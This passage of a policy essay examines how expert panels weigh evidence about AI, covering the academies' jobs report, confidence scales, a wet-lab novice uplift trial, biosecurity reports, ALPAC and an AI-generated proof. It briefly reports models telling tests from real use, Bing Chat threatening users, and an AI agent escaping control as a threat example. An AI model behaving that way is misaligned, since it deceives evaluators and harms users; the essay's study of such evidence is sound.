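The committee's main conclusions were similarly broad. AI could substantially raise productivity, the output from a given input of labour and other resources. By some estimates, annual productivity growth could rise from about 1.4 per cent to 3 per cent. (The summary mistakenly attaches these figures to GDP, an error that remained after the long review.) The gains might not reach most workers, because wages had grown more slowly than productivity for decades. AI would change the tasks that make up many jobs, especially in office work such as translation, customer service and programming,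 but its effect on the total number of jobs was hard to forecast. It might also partly offset the shortage of workers that ageing populations would cause in many countries.

The committee also stressed that employers and governments can influence the outcome. A system that reads medical scans can replace a radiologist or give the radiologist a second opinion, and designers can choose which to build.

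The most practical conclusion was that governments could not track AI's effects on work as they happened. Official statistics arrive slowly, while companies such as LinkedIn and the payroll firm ADP hold detailed, current data on jobs and pay. The committee suggested partnerships to share such data, and planning for extreme cases in which AI could do most of the work people do now. This advice has aged better than the descriptions of particular models because it becomes more useful as AI changes faster.

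Because its statement of task ruled out recommendations, the committee offered "opportunities" instead. The summary lists 28, nearly all worded as instructions, such as "Increase AI expertise within the federal government", so a reader could easily take them for recommendations. Reviewers would normally expect a recommendation to name someone who could carry it out, but the committee did not have to say which agency should act on each opportunity, rank the opportunities or estimate their cost. The list gave Congress little help in choosing among them.

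### Separate advisers in Europe

In the European Union, one group reviews the evidence and another makes the recommendations. SAPEA (Science Advice for Policy by European Academies), which brings together networks of academies from across Europe, appoints a working group of experts to write an evidence report, which outside reviewers then assess. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, a panel of up to seven scientists appointed by the European Commission, uses this report to write a separate opinion with recommendations.

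In 2023 the Commission asked how it could speed up the responsible use of AI in scientific research. SAPEA's evidence review and the advisers' opinion appeared in April 2024, less than a year later. SAPEA's experts examined how AI was changing research and what held European scientists back, including their limited access to computing power. The advisers' recommendations included a new European institute, spread over several sites, to give scientists computing power, data and training.

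Separating the evidence from the policy recommendations makes agreement easier. Experts who disagree about whether Europe needs a new institute can still agree on how much computing power its universities have. Readers can also accept the evidence even if they reject the recommendations. In an American report that contains both, critics of a recommendation may dismiss the findings too.

However, those making the recommendations may know less about the subject than the reviewers, and the institution they advise appoints them. The division also does not fully separate facts from policy, because the reviewers have to decide which facts matter, and evidence of a shortage of computing power already points towards buying more.

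In the jobs study, the academies also reviewed the evidence and left the recommendations to others, but Congress had not appointed anyone else to write them.

SAPEA was also much faster, but the comparison is not quite fair. SAPEA has continuing EU funding and an established relationship with the Commission, whereas the American academies needed a new contract and a new committee. SAPEA's question was also narrower.

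### What a rapid expert consultation gives up

The American academies have their own faster format, the rapid expert consultation, for narrow questions on which evidence already exists. For example, a consensus study would have taken far too long to help when the White House asked whether the coronavirus could spread through ordinary breathing. In a rapid consultation dated 1 April 2020, academy experts replied that the research was limited but consistent with that possibility.

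The format saves time mainly by doing without a large, balanced committee. The 2026 consultation on cybersecurity had three authors. A group that small can settle a disagreement in an afternoon, but it cannot represent as many disciplines or points of view as ten or fifteen people. The text also contains no recommendations and has only its authors' authority behind it, so an official who dislikes the conclusions can dismiss them as the opinion of three people.

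Even when the academies work quickly, their guidelines require experts other than the authors to examine every product before release, so someone still checks the facts.

Another advantage of the short format for AI is that the academies could run a new consultation every year, since any findings on what AI models can do would soon be out of date. Questions about how labour markets adjust to a new technology change more slowly, and there are decades of research on them, so they justify a full study. The jobs report covered both kinds of question, and its description of the technology went out of date much sooner than its economic analysis.

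### Does consensus hide disagreement?

Critics argue that a committee required to agree will settle on whatever its most cautious members can accept, and that readers will mistake the result for the view of every expert.

The firearms report gives the critics some support. Without Wilson's dissent, readers would not have known that a committee member thought the evidence on right-to-carry laws was good enough to draw a conclusion. The academies' 2016 report on genetically engineered crops drew a similar complaint. Two scientists challenged its findings in the journal *Nature Biotechnology*, and committee members and some of the report's reviewers later defended it, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Debate heats up* (2017). The site, which favours the technology, described the dispute as being about whether the committee had gone far enough in affirming the crops' safety. An overly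 cautious committee can therefore understate a technology's safety as well as its dangers.

The jobs report shows signs of the same caution. Of its 28 opportunities, 15 begin with a call for someone to support research, which economists of the left and right can usually agree on. This evidence is weakened by the statement of task, which specifically called for research opportunities. But the committee also called the scenario in which AI outperforms people at nearly everything "unlikely in the near future" without giving a probability or saying how many years it meant. One member might have read those words as a 1 per cent chance within 20 years, and another as a 30 per cent chance within five.

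One reply is that the need to agree improves the reasoning. A member who wants a sentence in the report has to persuade colleagues who know the subject and may dislike the conclusion, which is a harder test than writing an article alone. Governments also find agreed advice easier to use. The Stimson Center's *Applying Social and Behavioral Sciences to Human Security Needs* suggests that the search for consensus may partly explain why people have trusted the American academies for so long.

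A committee can also agree to report a disagreement. The jobs committee did this in its third finding, that large advances in AI are very likely but experts disagree about their details and timing. The finding doesn't show how the committee's own ten members were divided.

The philosopher Haixin Dang accepts that consensus reports are valuable when a consensus exists. *Minority Reports* (Dang 2024) argues that when scientists disagree, they should publish a minority report beside the majority's, because a majority report alone can hide conflicting reasons and evidence. The academies already allow minority reports but treat them as exceptions. Making them routine would have drawbacks, some of which Dang considers: they could divide the group, give fringe views a platform or serve powerful interests. On an AI panel, for example, a member employed by a developer could write a dissent for the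 company's lobbyists to quote.

A committee could show how its members' opinions differ without dissents, by agreeing on the text and publishing each member's forecasts in an appendix. The jobs committee could have accepted all eleven findings and still published ten estimates of the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all work by 2035. Congress would have learned more from those estimates than from the word "unlikely".

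## What counts as evidence about an AI system

If committee members published their forecasts, readers would see how far the members disagreed, but not whether any of the forecasts were well supported. That depends on the evidence and on how carefully the committee reasons from it.

### From finding to recommendation

An academy committee moves from findings to conclusions to recommendations, and each step needs further support. Suppose a committee finds that people with an AI chatbot did no better at some laboratory tasks than people with only a search engine. Before concluding that chatbots add little to the risk of a biological attack, it would have to argue that the tasks resemble what an attacker would do and that attackers will use similar chatbots. Before recommending that the government drop a planned rule, it would also have to weigh the rule's burdens against the harm it might prevent.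 Two committees could reach the same conclusion and recommend opposite things, because no experiment can settle how much risk a country should accept.

The National Academies expect a committee to explain the reasons for its findings, conclusions and recommendations. The reasons might include published research, analysis of data, and the pros and cons of the alternatives, including leaving things as they are. According to a standard note, printed for example in the National Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017), all three are based on the information a committee gathers and on its deliberations. The review guidelines set no minimum amount or type of evidence, so a lot is left to the members' judgment.

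### Wording confidence

American academy committees mostly choose their own words to express how confident they are. The National Research Council's *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010) kept the graded confidence terms of other climate assessments when drawing on them, but did not grade every statement of its own, partly for brevity.

Medicine and climate science have fixed scales for rating certainty. Medical reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain they are that an estimated effect is close to the true one. According to *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, randomised trials start at high certainty and other studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are prone to bias, imprecise, inconsistent with each other or only indirectly relevant, or if unwelcome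 results have probably gone unpublished. They can also raise it, for example if the effect is very large.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) told authors to judge their confidence in a finding from the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the degree of agreement (low, medium or high). Authors use the likelihood scale when they can put a probability on an outcome.

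| Scale | What it rates | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE certainty | How close an estimated effect is to the truth | High, moderate, low, very low |
| Climate confidence | Whether a finding is valid | Very high, high, medium, low, very low |
| Climate likelihood | The probability of an outcome | From "virtually certain" (99–100%) through "likely" (66–100%) and "unlikely" (0–33%) to "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) |

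In GRADE, the certainty of the evidence also determines how reviewers word a finding, so a minister who reads only that sentence of the report still learns how good the evidence is. As *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* explains, reviewers write that a treatment "reduces" a risk if certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if moderate, and "may reduce" it if low. If certainty is very low, they write that the effects are "very uncertain".

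A confidence scale can also make weak evidence look strong. The InterAcademy Council, a group of the world's academies, reviewed the climate panel's procedures in *Climate change assessments* (2010). According to the website Understanding Uncertainty, the reviewers objected to "high confidence" in statements with little evidence behind them, such as one that farm yields in Africa might fall by up to 50 per cent. It is easy to be confident in that statement because almost any outcome is consistent with "might" and "up to".

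GRADE suits questions about what an AI system does for its users, because researchers can run trials. The likelihood scale suits forecasts, but it would only partly have fixed the jobs report's undefined "unlikely", because the scale defines that word as any probability up to 33 per cent. "Very unlikely", which means at most 10 per cent, would have given Congress more information. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggested that each author write down their own estimate before discussion.

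### Ranking the evidence

The National Academies' review guidelines do not rank kinds of evidence. A panel that wants to know what an AI system enables people to do could reasonably rank them in the order below. A system card is a developer's description of a model and the tests the developer ran on it. A preprint is a research paper posted publicly before journal peer review.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can show | How it misleads |
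|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controlled trial | Whether access to AI changes what people achieve | It takes so long that the models are old by the end, and a small trial can miss a real effect |
| 2 | Peer-reviewed study | A result whose methods other experts have examined | Reviewers rarely repeat the work, and publication is slow |
| 3 | Government test | What a model can do, sometimes before release, as measured by people who do not sell it | Officials may withhold the methods, and they often need the developer's cooperation |
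| 4 | Preprint | A recent result with its methods open to criticism | Possibly no outsider has checked it |
| 5 | Developer's system card | Results from versions of a model that outsiders cannot use | The developer chooses what to test and what to publish |
| 6 | Benchmark score | How models compare on the same tasks | The tasks are tidier than real work |
| 7 | Incident report | That a failure or misuse has happened at least once | It gives no idea how often, and many incidents go unreported |
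| 8 | Expert testimony | Possible causes and dangers that nobody has measured | Experts can be confident and wrong |

Which evidence is strongest depends on the question. If a panel wants to know whether something can happen at all, one well-documented incident is better evidence than any trial. The labels "peer-reviewed" and "preprint" describe how research was released, not how good it is, so a careful trial in a preprint can be stronger evidence than a peer-reviewed paper about a benchmark.

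Benchmarks used to be more informative about danger than they are now. When AI models did worse than biologists on biology questions, a low score was a fairly good reason not to worry. But in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Models now beat experts on most such tests. A panel cannot tell from a high score how much the model would help someone in a real laboratory, where experiments fail and images are blurred. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) criticised existing benchmarks on similar grounds and introduced a new one with 100 routine tasks. The new benchmark may well be more realistic, but OpenAI is now testing its own products on a benchmark it designed.

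*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research showing that many safety benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly measured general ability, so a model can appear safer simply because it has become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. This second problem affects government tests and system cards as much as benchmarks.

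A panel should read system cards with the developer's interests in mind. A company gains from reassuring results, so its unwelcome admissions are more believable than its reassurances. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A panel should take that admission seriously, but it reflects the limits of the tests and does not mean that the companies had shown the models to be dangerous.

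Incidents often leave less evidence than their publicity suggests. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the causes. A panel could cite the incident as proof that a leading company had released a badly behaved chatbot, but could not use it to learn which design decisions to avoid.

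### Does AI help novices do laboratory biology?

Governments worry that AI could let people with no training make a dangerous virus. A narrower question is whether AI helps novices in the laboratory. The evidence on this comes from nearly every level of the ranking, and it conflicts.

Experts expected AI to help novices a lot with laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial then under way. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with AI would complete the trial's core tasks, against 12 per cent of those without. The 17 virologists in the group predicted 40 per cent with AI and 30 per cent without.

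*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, were randomly assigned to two groups. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, on tasks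 that together modelled the making of a virus. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. The results were compatible with a success rate with AI between a quarter of the rate without it and about 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for many more successes. A trial with so few would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had truly doubled the odds of success.

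Other results weakly suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered.

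The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of the trial's funders and had a representative on the advisory board. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. Advance registration and blind assessment make it much harder for a funder's wishes to affect the result, and a panel can check whether a trial used them.

The ranking puts the trial above the forecasts and the benchmarks. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the worst predictions, although there were only 17 of them, so that could be chance. The computer study was also a controlled comparison, so the panel should not discard it, but it measured a different outcome from the trial. AI clearly helped novices answer biology questions, while its effect on their practical work was small or at least hard to detect.

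#### Later models

The trial provides much less evidence about the models available in December 2026. According to a METR post that gives the views of one of the trial's senior authors, companies launched four new frontier models during the experiment. The results appeared six months after it ended. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmark tests can still be trusted. This trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark.

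There is some reason to expect newer models to help novices more if the study is repeated. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer made several of the most damaging mistakes. The wrong advice is a further possible explanation for the result, which had often been put down to laboratory work depending on practical skill that nobody can learn from text. But the reanalysis did not test newer models with novices in a laboratory, and other obstacles may still stop most beginners even if the advice is better.

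#### How a panel should word the answer

A reviewer using GRADE would first rate the trial's evidence as high certainty because the trial was randomised, then lower the rating for imprecision. For a question about today's models, the reviewer would lower it at least one more level, because evidence about 2025 models is indirect. The final rating would be moderate or low certainty for the models in the trial and low or very low for current ones. On the climate scale, a panel would probably write "limited evidence" and not assign a confidence level.

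"AI does not help novices do laboratory biology" would therefore be wrong, and so would "there is no evidence that AI helps". A panel could defend something like this:

In one randomised trial, access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Newer models may help more, but how much more is very uncertain.

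The wording includes the date of the models because the first sentence would soon be misleading without it. It leaves out the risk of an attack, which depends on many other factors. After learning the surprising result about novices in a laboratory, 65 of the forecasters again estimated the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Parry and colleagues report that 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and that the median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

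### Acting early or waiting for proof

A government that reads such a conclusion has to decide what to do before anyone knows more. If it acts early, it may impose rules that are useless or needlessly costly and then be unable to repeal them. If it waits for proof, people may suffer serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". It is harder to resolve for AI than for most technologies because the models change faster than researchers can study them.

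#### The case for evidence-based policy

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford computer scientist, and colleagues made the best-known case for evidence-based AI policy, first in a 2024 article and then more fully in the journal *Science* in July 2025. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI policy should secure the technology's benefits as well as limit its harms, so it should follow scientific understanding and not hype.
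2. Fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health policy relies on trials, while economic policy also uses theory. AI policy has no settled standard and no equivalent of GRADE.
3. The evidence that matters most concerns marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines.
4. Researchers cannot collect much of this evidence alone, because companies hold the information and control access to the models.
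5. Governments should therefore use policy to produce evidence as well as respond to it.

The practical proposals include encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harms afterwards and protecting independent researchers from legal threats. The group also favours if-then rules, in which a government decides in advance what it will do if particular evidence appears. People can agree on such rules even if they disagree about whether a danger is coming.

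The third premise is persuasive for questions like the one about laboratory novices. Hong's control group had the internet, so the trial measured marginal risk directly. The premise works less well for dangers with no earlier equivalent, such as an AI agent that escapes its developer's control, because they have no obvious baseline.

#### The case against waiting

Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in February 2025, in answer partly to Bommasani's 2024 article and partly to politicians and investors who had opposed AI rules for lack of evidence. They agree that evidence is indispensable. Their objection is to demanding too much of it before acting:

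1. The existing evidence about AI is biased. Companies disclose selectively, some harms are hard to measure, unprecedented harms leave no record, and much of the research comes from companies or people they have funded.
2. A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore systematically neglect some risks, including those that companies have reason to hide.
3. Industries have exploited such demands before. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to put off regulation.
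4. Rules about process, such as a duty to register a model or report an incident, are cheaper than rules about substance, which limit what a developer may do with a model. They also produce evidence.
5. Ignorance can therefore be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now.

They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and public versions of companies' safety documents.

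The tobacco comparison is weaker than the rest of the argument. It shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes one is doing so. Process rules can also be expensive to follow. A large developer may already carry out risk assessments, but a small one might struggle to pay an outside assessor, and companies can fill in forms without learning anything. Casper and colleagues reply that major developers have already promised to do much of what such rules require, and that courts and the public could compare the documents and expose empty ones. This reply is more convincing for large companies than for small ones.

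They also found that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and the co-founders of several AI companies, had commercial ties that the article did not disclose. The 2025 version listed its authors' ties. The omission does not weaken the argument.

The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both want governments to compel or encourage disclosure, and both cite the tobacco industry as a warning. They differ mainly on the burden of proof. The 2024 article argued that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that would be hard to reverse, while Casper and colleagues fear that officials will apply such a standard to everything. They would largely give the same advice on laboratory biology. Because the trial was imprecise, it is poor grounds for banning a model but an excellent reason to require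 or fund another trial.

An academy committee that accurately writes "the evidence is insufficient" can unintentionally give lobbyists a sentence to quote as advice to do nothing. The sentence would be harder to misuse if the committee also said whether the evidence is thin because researchers looked hard and found little, could not get the data, or never looked.

### Models that panels cannot examine

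The most important gap in a panel's evidence is often information about the newest model. Developers test models internally before release, and academy panels normally have no right to see those models or the full results. According to METR, developers plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, so even a panel with access could hardly organise a study before the model became public.

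Even released models can be hard to study. The public version usually refuses dangerous requests, so researchers have to get round its safeguards to learn what the model could do without them. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this often breaches the developer's terms of service, and researchers may lose access or face legal action. In 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection for such work. Outsiders can sometimes study models without the usual filters, as Hong's team did.

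A panel could instead rely on a government AI institute that has tested an unreleased model. The institute's staff have no product to sell, but they may have promised the developer confidentiality. If they can tell the panel only that a model "raised concerns", neither the panel nor its reviewers and readers can judge the test, and the public would have to take any conclusion based on it on trust. If the panel got access directly from the developer, the company could set conditions on publication or refuse access next time.

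The panel can at least limit its claims to the models it has evidence about, and state what result would change its mind. On laboratory biology, it could borrow from the forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues. They asked the forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the trial found 25 per cent of novices succeeding with AI and 5 per cent without it, and the median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak rose to 0.7 per cent. If a committee published a threshold of this kind, officials would have something to act on when the next trial's results are published, even if the committee had disbanded.

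## Judging what AI systems can do

A threshold, such as a certain share of novices completing a laboratory task with AI, helps officials only if somebody can tell when AI systems have reached it. This requires a capability judgment, which is an expert statement about what an AI system or class of systems can do. Experts make this judgment by weighing many capability evaluations, which are individual tests, along with other evidence, and deciding how far the results hold outside the tests. They do not have to decide whether the system is safe.

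### Four meanings of "can"

Someone who writes that an AI system can or cannot do something may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| The system does this now | Results from a fair sample of ordinary tasks, with the failures counted | It stays true of that system but soon stops describing AI in general |
| Experts can make it do this | One well-documented success; to deny the claim, a serious attempt by skilled people | A success stands for good, but a denial weakens as people find better methods, even if the model stays the same |
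| It will do this soon | Trends, known obstacles and the forecasters' past accuracy | Anyone can check it once the date passes, if the forecasters gave one |
| It never will | A proof or a law of nature that rules it out | One success refutes it |

Suppose a mathematician gets a model to prove a new theorem after fifty failed attempts and a lot of coaching. Experts can evidently get it to prove new theorems, but a student who types in a problem should not expect a proof.

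If evaluators give a model the same test four times, its average score estimates how well users can expect it to do on a single try. The share of problems that the model solves at least once in those four attempts is usually higher, and this share matters more to a specialist who can recognise a right answer.

Even a claim about what an AI system can do now can be wrong if the test is faulty. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists rechecked six widely used benchmarks. Most of the supposed errors they audited came from wrong reference answers, unclear questions or bad grading. After corrections, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over four attempts rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent on one set of physics questions. On another benchmark, the model solved 51 of the 54 problems that remained after the audit, counting a problem as solved if at least one of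 four attempts was correct. The physicists also removed some questions, so the old and new scores do not cover exactly the same test, but a panel that trusted the old scores would still have badly underestimated the model.

Claims that AI will never do something are hard to defend. Mathematicians have proved that no computer program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, and this will hold for any future AI. Most statements about the limits of AI lack this kind of support and describe present performance in words that sound permanent. In *Machine Translation*, Locke (1975) wrote that "Computers cannot predict meaning". The previous sentence called a remark from 1966 "still true", which suggests that Locke was describing the state of the art, but someone who read only the quoted sentence would probably think it described a permanent limit.

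### ALPAC and machine translation

From the mid-1950s the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency paid for research on using computers to translate foreign texts, especially Russian scientific papers. After about a decade they disagreed about whether the research was making progress, and in October 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise them. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), funded by the same three agencies and chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, first met in April 1964.

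ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gave two possible reasons for an agency to fund research on automatic language processing. The research might be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or it might clearly promise to save money, improve performance or meet a practical need soon. The committee thought the agencies had mostly been paying for practical results, so it judged the work mainly on those.

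#### The evidence on quality and cost

ALPAC defined machine translation as producing a useful translation by computer, with no human translation or editing. By that definition, nobody had achieved it for general scientific text. After eight years of work, Georgetown University's project had to use human editors in 1962, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. The US Air Force also edited its machine's output.

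One committee member, John Carroll of Harvard, ran an experiment in which people rated translated sentences for how intelligible they were and how faithfully they conveyed the original. Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, considers that the appendix describing this experiment had as much impact as the report itself. The committee described unedited machine output as mostly decipherable but sometimes misleading or wrong, and said it made "slow and painful reading".

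The committee also used a study by the American Institutes for Research that measured what readers got out of the translations. Readers of the Air Force's machine translations, raw or edited, did worse than readers of human translations of the same Russian documents:

| Compared with a human translation | Physics, raw | Physics, edited | Earth sciences, raw | Earth sciences, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
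| Accuracy | 10% lower | 3% lower | 16% lower | 5% lower |
| Reading speed | 21% slower | 11% slower | 21% slower | 11% slower |
| Comprehension | 29% lower | 13% lower | 25% lower | 23% lower |

The committee printed sample translations from four systems so readers could judge for themselves. One program often listed several possible translations of a word and left the reader to choose. In a list of plants it offered "onion/bow", because the Russian word means both.

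The Air Force's machine translation system took an average of 109 days to deliver an edited document, so it lacked the speed that might have led scientists to put up with poor English in a Russian paper. Outside contractors usually needed 65 days plus 1.3 days for every thousand words, or 78 days for a document of 10,000 words. In Hutchins's (2014) summary, the committee found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive.

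The committee also doubted that there was a problem to solve. The government spent only about $13 million a year on translation, and about 500 translators were registered as looking for work. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Scientists who needed to read a lot of Russian papers could learn to read those in their field in 200 hours or less.

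#### What ALPAC concluded

In its best-known sentence, ALPAC wrote that computers had not yet translated ordinary scientific writing unaided and that no such success was "in immediate prospect". The committee did not claim that computers would never succeed. In a footnote, it acknowledged that several experiments had produced excellent translations of simple or selected texts, but it considered these results of no practical significance.

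The committee was right about its own time, and apparently about the near future too, since Locke saw much the same obstacles nine years later. But it did not say how long a period "immediate" covered, or what result should lead the agencies to reconsider.

"Language and Machines", the 1966 report of a US National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by John Pierce, recommended less support for projects aiming at machine translation in the short term. It called for more work on helping human translators, partly with machine aids such as automatic dictionaries, and for basic research on language to continue. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy committee that reviewed the report, passed on a fear that agencies reading it in isolation would cut basic research too. Pierce therefore added a statement asking for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language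 with computers, at four or five centres.

#### The fall in funding

The warning had little effect. Nelson (1967) counted only a few American institutions still working on machine translation, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Hutchins wrote in 1996 that the report had ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, but *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins 2001) put the gap at "more than a decade". Pangeanic, a translation company, considers the effect partly exaggerated because some projects continued, including one at Wayne State University. The sponsors were already worried about the lack of progress when they appointed the committee, so they might have cut the money anyway.

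Critics later argued that ALPAC had been short-sighted, because it judged a young field by whether it was already useful. It also considered only what the American government needed, which was mostly translation into English. A country with other needs could reasonably have decided differently. Canada, which has two official languages, was using a computer to translate its weather forecasts by the late 1970s.

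Defenders of the report usually reply that critics forget half of it. The blog post *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008) recalls the report's "more positive message" and takes its title from Pierce's comparison of language research with particle physics. Pierce had also warned that small experiments with language had proved "seriously deceptive" and that the real problems appeared only with large enough grammars, dictionaries and collections of text. Translation programs did later improve greatly by learning from very large collections of text.

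Critics of the ALPAC report are right about funding but not about its judgment of what machine translation could do. Research can be worth funding for what it might produce in twenty years, even if the technology does not work now and will not work soon. ALPAC did make a separate case for long-term research, but much of it was in a letter at the front of the report, and the main text was about the failure of machine translation.

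### *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*

Nearly sixty years later, another academy committee had to judge a technology that was improving much faster. In 2023 President Biden ordered a study of AI and biosecurity, which led to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The committee concentrated on AI tools trained on biological data, such as gene and protein sequences, and on whether these tools could help someone design a pathogen that could cause an epidemic. The Department of Defense and the National Academy of Sciences paid for the study.

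The committee reviewed published research and heard from experts at three public meetings between August and October 2024. It used no classified information and, according to the National Academies' introduction, did not try to assess threats from particular groups or countries. It covered language models trained specifically on biological data but not general-purpose chatbots, which Hong and colleagues later tested with laboratory novices. Its conclusions therefore concern tools for specialists and do not cover whether ChatGPT could help an amateur.

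The committee examined where AI makes a difference in biological engineering, which is a cycle of designing something, building it, testing it and learning from the result. It found that AI helped most with generating ideas and designs. Someone still had to build and test the design in a laboratory, and AI did not necessarily make that easier.

The committee reached three main conclusions about harmful designs:

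- AI tools could already design toxins, but the damage would probably be local, since a toxin does not spread from person to person.
- They might be able to model particular features linked to how severe a disease an existing virus or bacterium causes. Too little data and the complexity of biology limited what they could do.
- No available tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no datasets that could be used to train one.

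The press release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), stated the last conclusion more plainly, saying that no such tool could design "a completely new virus".

The committee expected these conclusions to become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials make specific checks when particular datasets or abilities appear. It chose datasets as an early sign because developers need them before they can train a model. For example, if researchers clearly linked the genetic sequences of viruses to the severity of disease, officials should check whether AI models could predict or design that severity. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to copy itself, they should assess the risk of a biological weapon.

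#### The viruses designed later in 2025

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, and Stanford University announced that they had used AI to design complete virus genomes and that some of the resulting viruses worked. The viruses infect only bacteria and cannot make people ill.

The National Academies had published their report six months earlier. Its conclusion was correct as a description of what anyone had publicly done by March 2025, and the committee had included the word "currently". The new result made the conclusion much more doubtful as a claim about what experts could make AI do, because the AI models that the team drew on were already public when the report came out, and within months specialists had obtained working viruses with them. The committee had found no demonstration of the ability, which is weaker evidence that AI lacks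 it than a serious attempt that failed.

The statement about data looks less accurate in hindsight. If a team could train a model to design working viruses by September, suitable data for at least some kinds of virus almost certainly existed in March.

The committee wrote "a virus" without specifying one that infects people, so an official reading the press release could not have known that bacterial viruses did not count. The committee's defenders can point out that its task concerned epidemics. The committee explained in its summary that AI models could not accurately predict how a virus causes disease or spreads, and a virus that infects bacteria does not refute that. People can also dispute whether the new genomes were "completely new", since they belong to a known family of viruses.

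So the conclusion was correctly dated but too broadly worded. The committee's list of signs held up better. The September result came close to the last sign on the list, a model that can predictably generate a new virus, although most of the designs the team tested did not work. An official who had kept the list, rather than remembering only the conclusion, would have been less surprised by the news and would have known that it was time to reassess the risk.

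In late 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* still stressed that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design in a laboratory before anyone knows whether it has practical use.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Both academy committees had to judge a whole field, but in autumn 2026 five physicists and mathematicians took on the much narrower task of checking one result. OpenAI had announced an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics.

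In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October, OpenAI said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand its new results. David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the Yang–Mills group. The other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. No academy or government appointed the five. Jaffe had co-written the official description of the prize problem.

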